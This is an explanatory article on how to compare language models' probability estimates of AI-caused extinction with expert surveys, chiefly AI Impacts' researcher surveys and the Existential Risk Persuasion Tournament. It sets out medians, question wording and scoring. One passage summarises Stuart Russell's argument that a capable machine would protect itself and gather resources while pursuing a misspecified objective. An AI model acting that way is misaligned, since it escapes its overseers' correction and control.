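# Using expert surveys on AI risk to judge language models' answers

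## What it means to compare a model's answer with experts' answers

Large language models are AI systems that learn to write text from very large collections of it. When asked for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, they usually give a number. Researchers have asked thousands of human experts much the same question in several surveys, so it is natural to judge a model's answer by comparing it with theirs. How well that works depends on which experts answered and what the comparison is meant to show.

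Since 2022, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked AI researchers how probable it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no time limit. AI Impacts also asks narrower versions, so we will call this one the general extinction question. Suppose a model answers 10%. This is realistic, since Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 models and got a median answer of 10%. Is 10% high, low or ordinary?

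A model's answer of 10% can look high or low depending on who was surveyed, when, and how. It looks high compared with the answers of the researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median was 5%. It looks ordinary compared with the answers from December 2024, when the median had risen to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey. It looks very low compared with the answers of an audience at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that this audience answered a slightly altered version of the question before the event began, and that the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%. The paper attributes the gap between the audience and the AI researchers to several factors: the audience had chosen to come, the wording differed, they ticked bands instead of writing a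 number, and more than two years had passed.

### Where the experts' answers come from

The largest source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs by emailing people who have recently published at leading AI venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The survey has had four rounds, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Respondents fill in an online questionnaire and see only a random selection of the questions, so fewer people answer any one question than take the survey. In 2023, for example, 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the general extinction question.

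The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was much smaller and slower. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers. Others were superforecasters, people who had a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions but did not necessarily know the subject. Over the four months, participants made forecasts and argued with one another about them. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers gave them incentives to be accurate and to write rationales that improved other people's forecasts.

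Some polls are small and survey only AI safety researchers, who work to prevent harm from advanced AI. They typically collect a few dozen to about a hundred answers through a short online form. "Expert" can mean one of these researchers or someone highly skilled in machine learning. One reason to treat the two groups separately is that many people in the second have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found in a survey of AI experts more generally.

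### Reference distributions

Each of these sources can supply a reference distribution, which is the spread of a defined group's answers to a question, used as the standard for a model's answer. Each respondent to the general extinction question gave a single number, so a wide distribution means that the respondents disagreed with each other. It does not measure how sure any one of them was.

Unless experts largely agree, their median alone doesn't show how unusual a model's answer is. If a hundred experts all answered between 4% and 6%, with a median of 5%, a model that answered 10% would be giving an answer that no expert gave. The median could also be 5% with answers running from zero to well over half, which is closer to what AI Impacts found. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 47% of those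 who got the general extinction question in 2023 answered 10% or more. A model that answers 10% is therefore at double the median but only a little past the middle of the ranking.

The XPT gives little reason to think that the disagreement is noise that would disappear if the experts talked to each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters were about as far apart after four months of discussion as before, even though they had incentives to share the best arguments. When two groups give different answers, a single figure for both may fall at a value in between that few people in either group would defend, while the whole distribution shows where each group stands.

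### Mean, median and percentile

Reports of expert surveys often give just one number, and it matters a good deal whether that number is the mean or the median. Suppose five people answer the general extinction question with 1%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 13%. The mean is the sum divided by five, which is 6%, and the median is the middle answer, 5%. If the most worried person changes her answer from 13% to 88%, the mean rises to 21%, which is far from all five answers, while the median stays at 5%.

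A percentile gives a position in the same ordering. 80% of the answers are at or below the 80th percentile, and the median is the 50th percentile. The "middle 90%" of a set of answers runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Kauk calculates that for the researchers of 2023 it ran from 0% to 70%. A model's answer of 10% is higher than four of the five people's answers, both before and after the worried person changes her mind. But her change alone moves the model's answer from four percentage points above the mean to eleven below it.

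In real surveys of AI risk, as in the second version of the example, a minority of respondents give very high answers, which pulls the mean above the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% from the 2023 wave, for a version of the question that asks about the next 100 years, but leaves out the median, which was 5%. A model's answer of 10% would therefore seem a little low to someone who knows only the mean and high to someone who knows only the median. The mean is a legitimate way to pool everybody's probabilities with equal weight, but it is a poor guide to what a typical respondent thinks. A comparison is nearly useless unless readers can tell which of the two it uses.

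### Whether the model's view is typical of a group

People who compare a model's answer with a survey may mean to claim that the model's view is typical of some group, that the model overstates or understates the risk, or that the model is repeating what people have written. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

Typicality is the most modest of them. It needs a representative sample, meaning that respondents' views must resemble those of the group they represent. If worried researchers are more likely to respond than unworried ones, adding a thousand more responses will make the estimate more precise but leave the same bias. This is why Grace and colleagues limited the clues about the survey's content that people saw before deciding whether to take part.

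The expert group also needs to be described accurately. ESPAI samples people who published at particular venues in a particular year, which is a narrower group than "AI experts". Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at those venues. So a finding that 10% is an ordinary answer among published AI researchers may not hold for the people who build the largest models. The XPT's 169 participants are even harder to treat as a cross-section of any profession, because its organisers wanted particular kinds of expertise and a willingness to work for months.

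When a comparison covers many models, each model may give an answer that would be unremarkable from a researcher, while together they agree far more closely than researchers do. Kauk found this pattern and warns that AI systems may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". Models as a group are typical of experts only if their answers match the spread of experts' answers as well as the centre.

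### Whether the model overstates or understates the risk

One needs to know something about the risk itself to call 10% too high, and a survey helps only if there is evidence that the group surveyed is accurate. AI Impacts is fairly careful on this point. It says in the *FAQ* on its methods that the median view among researchers is that there is at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. This claim about researchers' opinions would be true even if those opinions were badly wrong.

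Grace and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that their respondents' opinions are accurate. The respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly. Their answers also differ so widely that not many of them can be near the truth. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. However, the average of many noisy guesses can be more accurate than the individual guesses. In the XPT, taking the median of participants' forecasts on short-run questions improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But averaging works by cancelling errors in opposite directions, so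 it doesn't remove an error that most of the group shares.

The model's and experts' answers cannot be scored against a known outcome, as forecasts ordinarily are, because the event has not happened. The general extinction question also has no deadline, so no date will settle the answer as "no". If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the answers. Permanent disempowerment might leave survivors, but they would have to establish that it was permanent.

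Even with a deadline, the outcome can't fairly test forecasts of extinction. Suppose forecasts of whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 are graded with the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If humanity survives, a forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 and a forecast of 1% scores (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001, so the lower forecast does better. If humanity goes extinct, the 10% forecast scores 0.81 and the 1% forecast scores about 0.98, so the higher forecast does better, but nobody is left to compare them. Anyone able to compare the scores would therefore find that the lower forecast did better, whether or not the danger was real.

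The next best thing would be to trust the extinction estimates of people who are accurate on questions that do have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions whose outcomes are known. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. So far, a good record on short-run questions gives little help in choosing between low and high estimates of existential risk.

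Some critics distrust the whole exercise for this reason. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. I think Khlaaf's objection, if it holds, applies to the experts' numbers as much as to the model's. We can still say whether a model's answer is typical of the experts', because what a group of researchers answered in 2023 is a matter of record. But we can't conclude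 that the model exaggerates because its answer is above the experts' median, unless we have separate grounds for trusting the experts.

### Whether the model is repeating what people have written

A language model's training text may include a survey's questions, its published results or newspaper articles about them, which is usually called contamination. If a model gives the same figure as a survey it may have absorbed, we can't tell from the match alone whether the figure came from recall or from something more like a judgment. Kauk thinks recall of this broad kind is the more likely explanation for his models' answers.

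A test needs results that the model cannot have seen. The latest ESPAI wave is unusually suitable because AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. A model without web access whose training text ends before September 2026 cannot have read them. The median also rose from 5% to 10% between the waves, so a model that repeats the old figure will not match the new one.

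Even so, the inference is weaker than it looks, because a model that answers 10% without having seen the new results may have learned the number elsewhere. One of AI Impacts' narrower questions, about human inability to control advanced AI, already had a median of 10% in the earlier waves, and *The AI Risk Spectrum*, from 2025, lists estimates of 10–20% for Hinton and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Testing a model on results it hasn't seen can rule out that it copied that particular survey, but not that it picked up the figure from the same public discussion the researchers were following when they filled in the questionnaire.

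## Taking a distribution from the AI Impacts surveys

ESPAI is usually the first place to look for a reference distribution, because it is large and AI Impacts publishes the anonymized individual answers. But the answers on extinction vary with the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction in four ways, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance of disaster ranged from 38% to 51%. Anyone who takes a distribution from the survey has to know who answered and which question they were asked.

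### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts chooses experts by where they have published rather than by reputation. For the 2023 wave, its team listed the roughly 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). Grace and colleagues report that the team found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, wrote to all of them, and paid $50 for a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, about 15% of those whose address worked.

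An "expert" here is therefore someone who has recently published machine-learning research, not necessarily a specialist in AI risk or a trained forecaster. This rule is easy to check and leaves the organisers little room to favour people who share their views. It also brings in many people who have not thought much about AI risk. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Many were also fairly new to research, since the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

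The exact list of venues seems to matter little. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted only authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and when it added the other four venues in 2023, the new respondents' opinions were much like everyone else's. Respondents' backgrounds matter somewhat more. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. It was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little. As Grace and colleagues point out, people may think a lot about AI risk because it already worries them, so the difference doesn't show that thinking about the subject raises anyone's estimate or that the 9% is the better-informed figure.

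### Who answered which question

Respondents saw a random selection of the questions, but everybody got one about the overall impact of advanced AI, and 2,704 people answered it. Towards the end, each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction. About half got the general question and a quarter got each of the other two.

Only 655 people answered the question about extinction within 100 years because most of the rest received one of the other two versions. Some readers have wrongly concluded that three quarters of the respondents refused to answer or dropped out. The three versions together drew 2,637 answers, 95% of everyone who took the survey.

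Because each respondent saw a randomly assigned version of the question, each group is a fair sample of the respondents. If two groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must be the reason.

### The three extinction questions

All three questions ask about the same outcome, human extinction or similar disempowerment. In the general question the cause is "future AI advances" and there is no deadline. The control question, as we can call it, also has no deadline, but its cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years". Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023, shown here with the question on overall impact, which asks about "extremely bad" outcomes:

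| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The mean answer to the control question was 3.2 percentage points higher than the mean answer to the general question, although it should have been lower. The general question covers extinction caused by humans losing control of AI as well as other cases, such as people deliberately using AI to kill. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because given how widely the answers vary, the means of two groups this size would typically differ by only about 1.2 points through luck alone. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture.

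A deadline can only lower a probability, and the mean answer to the 100-year question is at least lower than the mean without a deadline. But the difference is under two percentage points, and the medians are the same. Either most respondents think that the danger, if there is one, will come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. We can't tell which from the survey, because nobody answered both versions.

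AI Impacts' claim that the median researcher sees a risk of at least 5% still holds, since a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance overall. But a lower limit is not enough to judge a model's answer, and the choice of question version matters. An answer of 10% is double the median for the general question but equal to the median for the control question.

The sensible rule is to compare a model's answer with the survey answers to the same version of the question, even if the model reasons only about loss of control, as it often will. When Kauk asked models to name the most likely cause of the disaster, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI. But he had used the general question to ask for the probability, so the right comparison is the 1,321 answers to that question.

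### The question that divides 100% among outcomes

For the question on overall impact, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The mean answers were 23% for "extremely good", 29% for "on balance good", 21% for "more or less neutral", 18% for "on balance bad" and 9% for "extremely bad", for which the example given was human extinction.

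The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, lower than the 16.2% for the general extinction question. One might expect it to be higher, because the category includes disasters other than extinction and respondents only had to consider futures in which very powerful AI exists. The format probably explains part of the gap. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so putting 50% on one left only 50% for the other four. Someone asked only about extinction can write 50% without thinking about other outcomes.

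Grace and colleagues report that when another team put these five outcomes to NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, the median for "extremely bad" was lower, at 2%.

It is better to compare a model's five numbers with individual researchers' answers, which keep each person's five numbers together, than with the medians or means. The medians were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%. No respondent could have given that set of answers, so it represents a typical respondent poorly. The means add up to 100%, but they blend optimists with pessimists.

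In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 5% or more. So if a model puts the risk of extinction at 10%, that alone doesn't make its overall outlook pessimistic by the standards of AI researchers.

### The shape of the 2023 distribution

The general extinction question is the best choice for most comparisons, and the distribution of its answers is very lopsided. The mean is more than three times the median, and the middle 90% of answers run from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, is 23 percentage points.

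The researchers' answers cluster at the low end, with a long tail towards 100%. They can't follow a bell curve, because one with a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points would have about a quarter of researchers giving a probability below zero. The mean and standard deviation alone are therefore not enough to reconstruct the distribution.

The answers also cluster on round numbers, although respondents could type any number. The published median is 5%, so at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more. That leaves at most about 3% of respondents in between, so hardly anyone can have answered 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%.

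Because answers cluster this way, with so few between 5% and 10%, the median will usually be one or the other, and it switches when the share of people answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the control question, so the median doubled although the share was only about four percentage points higher. A rise in the median from 5% to 10% therefore may not mean that the typical researcher has become twice as worried. It helps to check the share answering 10% or more before drawing a conclusion.

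Clustering also affects how we rank a model's answer. Almost no researcher answered 7%, but a model that gives this answer is near the middle of the distribution, with about half of the researchers below it and about half above. A model that answers 10% is above 53% of researchers, but many of the other 47% probably answered exactly 10% too. A careful comparison therefore gives the share of researchers below the model's answer and the share equal to it separately.

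For the same reason, "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" are very different claims in this survey. Grace and colleagues use both for the same percentages, with "at least" in the abstract and the chart of these results, and "greater than" in a passage of the main text. The chart is probably right, but confirming that would require the individual answers.

### How much the wording can matter

The extinction questions are very similar, so they are a weak test of how wording affects answers. The same survey contains a much stronger test. AI Impacts asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, and asked others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two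 dates should be close.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 waves, so it is not a fluke of one sample.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Respondents who got the question about machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the question about labor had no such instruction, and they first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing particular jobs may make people think of specific obstacles.

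The question format also had a large effect on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible. Some respondents gave the number of years until it had a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, twice as long.

AI Impacts stresses that the answers about extinction were much steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% however it asked. That is good evidence that the typical researcher will not give a number close to zero when asked for a percentage. It is weaker evidence about what researchers would say in a different format, because all four questions ask for percentages. When the experiment with college graduates mentioned earlier changed the format to "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the estimates fell sharply.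 No one has established whether AI researchers would react in the same way.

A reference distribution from ESPAI records how researchers answered one question in one format. If a model is given a reworded version of that question, its answer may differ from theirs only because of the rewording.

### What "extinction or similar" leaves unclear

The ESPAI question covers both human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", though headlines often report the result as a 5% chance of extinction. AI Impacts added the second part to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. As a result, nobody knows how much of each answer is about literal extinction. One respondent's 10% could be nearly all extinction, while another's could be 1% extinction and 9% a world in which humans survive but no longer decide anything important.

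It's unclear how much of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was for literal extinction. Grace and colleagues observe that these answers were close to those on the extinction questions, which might mean that respondents had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind. But AI Impacts also reports that some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments, and that AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction. It concludes that literal extinction may be a small part of the total. I find this more persuasive, because the similarity between the answers doesn't show whether respondents meant extinction or disempowerment.

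The survey also doesn't define "disempowerment". Suppose people gradually hand over most decisions to AI systems, live comfortably, and can't take the decisions back. Some respondents would call this permanent and severe disempowerment, and others would call it a good outcome. Part of the disagreement among researchers may therefore be about what the question means.

One reason to give a model the survey's exact wording is that its answer is then subject to the same ambiguity as the researchers' answers. If evaluators instead ask whether AI will "kill everyone", the answers are no longer comparable, because that question covers a smaller set of disasters. A model could give the same answer as the researchers to the survey question and still give a much lower probability to this one.

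### Questions about alignment and safety research

An extinction estimate summarizes a person's outlook in one number. ESPAI also includes questions on more specific disputes about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The answers can show whether a model that matches researchers on extinction risk also resembles them in other respects.

One set of questions starts from an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that the danger lies in machines that are very good at making decisions, whether or not they are conscious. Human values are so hard to pin down that a machine's objective will probably leave some of them out, and pursuing the objective hard often pushes the things it leaves out to extremes. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got what he asked for when he wished that everything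 he touched would turn to gold. The machine will also tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any objective.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full results for the 1,322 people who said whether the argument points at an important problem. Of these, 13% called the problem one of the most important in the field, 41% called it very important and 32% moderately important, while 9% thought it was real but not important and 5% thought it was not a real problem. Most also thought it was harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI.

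Although the researchers tended to rate the problem as important and difficult, only 31% said that it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% said that it was less valuable. If a model answers that the problem is very important and also much more valuable to work on, its answer on importance matches that of the largest group of researchers, but its answer on value matches that of only 9%.

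Another question is how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. AI Impacts defines safety research as research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI and not to make it more capable. Of 1,329 respondents, 34% answered "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same", 6% "less" and 2% "much less". Half of them saw an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI models, which made no detectable difference to the answers.

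Researchers can support safety research and still doubt that public worries are well founded. In a separate group of 671 respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due, almost entirely or to a large extent, to misunderstandings of AI research.

The answers to these questions are ordered categories, which can't be treated like probabilities. The gap between 5% and 10% is five percentage points, but the gap between "more" and "much more" has no measured size. Researchers often number the categories from 1 to 5 and take an average, which assumes that all the steps are equal. On the question about safety research, the median answer is "more". Models that answer "about the same" and "much more" are both one step away from it, but the data don't show that they are equally far from it in substance. It is safer to compare shares, such as the 70% of researchers who chose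 "more" or "much more".

Some categories also change meaning over time. A researcher who answered "more" in October 2023 was comparing the ideal amount of safety research with the amount at the time. A model that answers today may be using a different amount for comparison, so whether the two answers match may not show whether they agree on the ideal. The question about Russell's argument is less affected, at least where it asks only whether the problem is important.

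Categories do have the advantage that everyone chooses from the same five options, so there are no extreme numbers to skew the average and no zeros to interpret.

### What a user should write down

Two people can derive different reference distributions from the same ESPAI wave. To let others check the comparison, a user should record a few choices, starting with which question the answers come from. Citing only "the 2023 AI Impacts survey" is ambiguous, because different questions in it produced medians of 5% and 10%.

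Pooling the three extinction questions gives 2,637 answers instead of 1,321, but gains little. The general question already has enough answers to estimate its respondents' mean to within a percentage point or so, and pooling changes that mean only from 16.2% to about 16.6%. The pooled distribution also doesn't belong to any single question that one could ask a model. Adding the answers about "extremely bad" outcomes would be worse, because it would count the same people twice.

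Anyone taking a distribution from the survey also has to decide how to treat zeros. At least one respondent in twenty answered 0% or very close to it. Some may think the disaster is impossible, while others may have rounded something like 0.01% to a whole number. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says she wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. Cleaning can also make small answers less precise, since the team's rule turned entries such as "<20" into 20 and would turn "<1" into 1.

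Replacing answers of 0% with a very small probability doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. It matters a great deal on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by the same amount, because such a scale has no zero. For example, five people might answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. To average these answers on a logarithmic scale, we multiply them together and take the fifth root, which gives zero unless we replace the first answer or leave it out. If we replace it with 0.1%, the average is about 3%. If we replace it with 0.0001%, the average is about 0.8%, and if we leave it out, the average of the other four is about 7%. The median is 5% with either replacement. Kauk avoids most of this problem by using the logarithmic scale only for his chart, where he draws every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of the axis.

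The last choice is between the individual answers and a published summary. A summary is enough for quoting a median. Finding the percentile of a model's answer, the size of the cluster at 10% or the results for a subgroup requires the individual answers, which AI Impacts has put on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research data. The individual answers also help guard against misprints. On a question about whether users in 2028 will be able to know an AI system's true reasons for its choices, the AI Impacts page lists 5% of respondents as answering "very unlikely", while Grace and colleagues give 26%. The shares on the AI Impacts page add up to only 80%, so the 5% is almost certainly an error.

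The whole record can fit in one sentence. For Kauk's comparison, it would be something like: "We used the 1,321 individual answers to the general extinction question from October 2023, did not pool them with answers to other versions, and left zeros as zeros in the calculations but moved them to the bottom of the axis in the chart."

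## Taking a distribution from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

ESPAI respondents spend about 15 minutes on a questionnaire, while XPT participants had four months to work out and defend their forecasts. Anyone who thinks quick survey answers are careless may therefore prefer the XPT. But the XPT gives two very different reference distributions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A model that answers 1% is well below the experts' median and well above the superforecasters'.

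### Who took part

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that the tournament's experts either published on a particular danger or worked in industry and had a strong record on frontier topics in AI or biological risk. The superforecasters had earned their title in earlier forecasting projects by answering questions, such as who would win a foreign election, very accurately over a year or two.

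People could also volunteer. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to fill in an interest form about their views on existential risk. Many users of that forum already regard existential risk as a pressing problem. Specialists who had never taken the subject seriously were less likely to see the notice, and less likely to spend months on the tournament if they did. This may have pushed the experts' forecasts up. Because there was no fixed list of invited people, nobody can calculate a response rate like ESPAI's 15%.

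The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though accounts disagree. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, swaps the two numbers. But the same write-up counts 88 superforecasters among those who answered the AI questions, which is impossible if only 80 took part.

Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Others worked on nuclear war, biological risk, climate change or existential risk in general, so anyone comparing a model's answers with those of "the XPT experts" should specify whether they mean the 30 or all 80. A median from 30 people also needs an interval around it, because recruiting a few different people could have changed it noticeably.

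### The four stages

In the first stage participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. The organisers then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields. In the third stage they merged these into teams of both experts and superforecasters. In the last stage each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage and had to give reasons for them, and by the end they had written more than five million words.

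All participants answered the questions about existential risk. Each also got 45 randomly selected shorter-run questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI experiment by 2024, and could choose to answer more.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that this design and its prizes would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, and that the two groups would converge on good forecasts. The groups did not converge in most risk categories.

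### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Organisers can't wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. The closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts, the higher the participants scored.

Suppose the experts' median is 3%. If one participant believes the risk is 20%, another believes it is 0.01%, and both predict that the experts will say 3%, they score equally well on that prediction. The score rewards participants for knowing what other people think. Their own forecasts, which we want to compare with a model's answer, affect it only indirectly.

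Reciprocal scoring rests on a guess that when good forecasters have to predict each other's forecasts without talking, their best approach may be to study the evidence, because the others will be studying it too. In an earlier randomized experiment with panels that worked independently, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as the Brier score did. In the XPT, however, participants could learn what others thought by reading their forecasts.

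People who scored well at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar reports that among the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for five AI experts. If people who predict others well also predict the world well, this is a reason to trust the low forecasts more. But the evidence is thin, because the top fifth included only five experts and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may already know each other's opinions.

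### How discussion and dropout change the forecasts

ESPAI respondents fill in the questionnaire alone, so the 1,321 answers are separate opinions. XPT teammates read the same arguments, so their forecasts aren't independent. If one persuasive person moved a team of five from 1% to 4%, all five forecasts would rise because of one new argument. Treating the five as independent would make the group's median look more certain than it is.

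Few participants changed their minds much, even within teams, so discussion probably distorted the final distributions less than the tournament's design would suggest. A user who wants something closer to survey answers could take the first-stage forecasts, but the organisers had given participants background material that included earlier expert estimates before they made even these.

Dropout is harder to allow for. The organisers sent out one more survey after the tournament, and the 78 superforecasters who answered it had a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all 88. For AI experts, the median was 2% among the 21 who answered and 3% among all 29. In both groups, those who didn't answer tended to have given higher forecasts. The medians can therefore move by a third or more when a few people stop taking part, though these figures don't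 measure dropout during the tournament itself.

### What participants forecast about AI

The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. For the XPT, AI extinction meant that AI causes humans to die out or reduces the world's population below 5,000. An AI catastrophe meant that AI causes more than 10% of humans to die within five years. Hadshar gives these medians:

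| Event | Group | Number of forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only eight times for 2100. The gap in percentage points grows from about 0.02 to 2.6. Karger thinks either measure can be the right one, depending on the purpose. Someone who multiplies the probability by the damage to get an expected loss should use the ratio, while someone who wants to bring the risk below a fixed level, such as 5%, should use percentage points.

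Whether we compare forecasts by percentage points or by ratio can change which group a model appears to resemble. Suppose a model puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.5%, when the AI experts' median is 3% and the superforecasters' is about 0.4%. The model is closer to the superforecasters in percentage points (about 1.1 away, against 1.5 for the experts), but closer to the experts by ratio, because its forecast is half the experts' median and about four times the superforecasters'.

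The disagreement within each group is even larger than the disagreement between them. Among superforecasters who answered above 0%, the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. This spread is almost invisible on a chart with a linear scale, because half of all superforecasters answered between 0% and 0.38%. Most AI experts' answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty, with two far below the rest. The 15 or so general existential-risk specialists agreed more closely, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten or more.

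A single XPT distribution that combined everybody would mean little. Superforecasters outnumber AI experts by three to one in the answers about extinction, so the combined median would be much closer to the superforecasters' median. If the organisers had recruited 88 AI experts and 29 superforecasters, the same opinions would have produced a much higher median.

The tournament's figures for extinction from any cause are also easy to mistake for its AI figures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The experts here include people who don't specialise in AI. Karger himself gives these numbers as the AI figures at one point in his interview. A model that answers 6% for AI extinction would look typical if compared with the experts' median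 for all causes, but its answer is twice the AI experts' median for AI extinction.

When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI despite their low forecasts. So a model's answer that puts the risk below 1% and still recommends more spending on AI safety is consistent by the superforecasters' standards.

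### Why the XPT and ESPAI figures can't share a scale

The XPT's 3% and ESPAI's 5% are answers to different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that published researchers are more worried than the XPT's AI experts. ESPAI's general extinction question has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, while the XPT question covers only the death of nearly everyone by 2100. The same person could consistently give a low answer to the XPT question and a high answer to ESPAI's.

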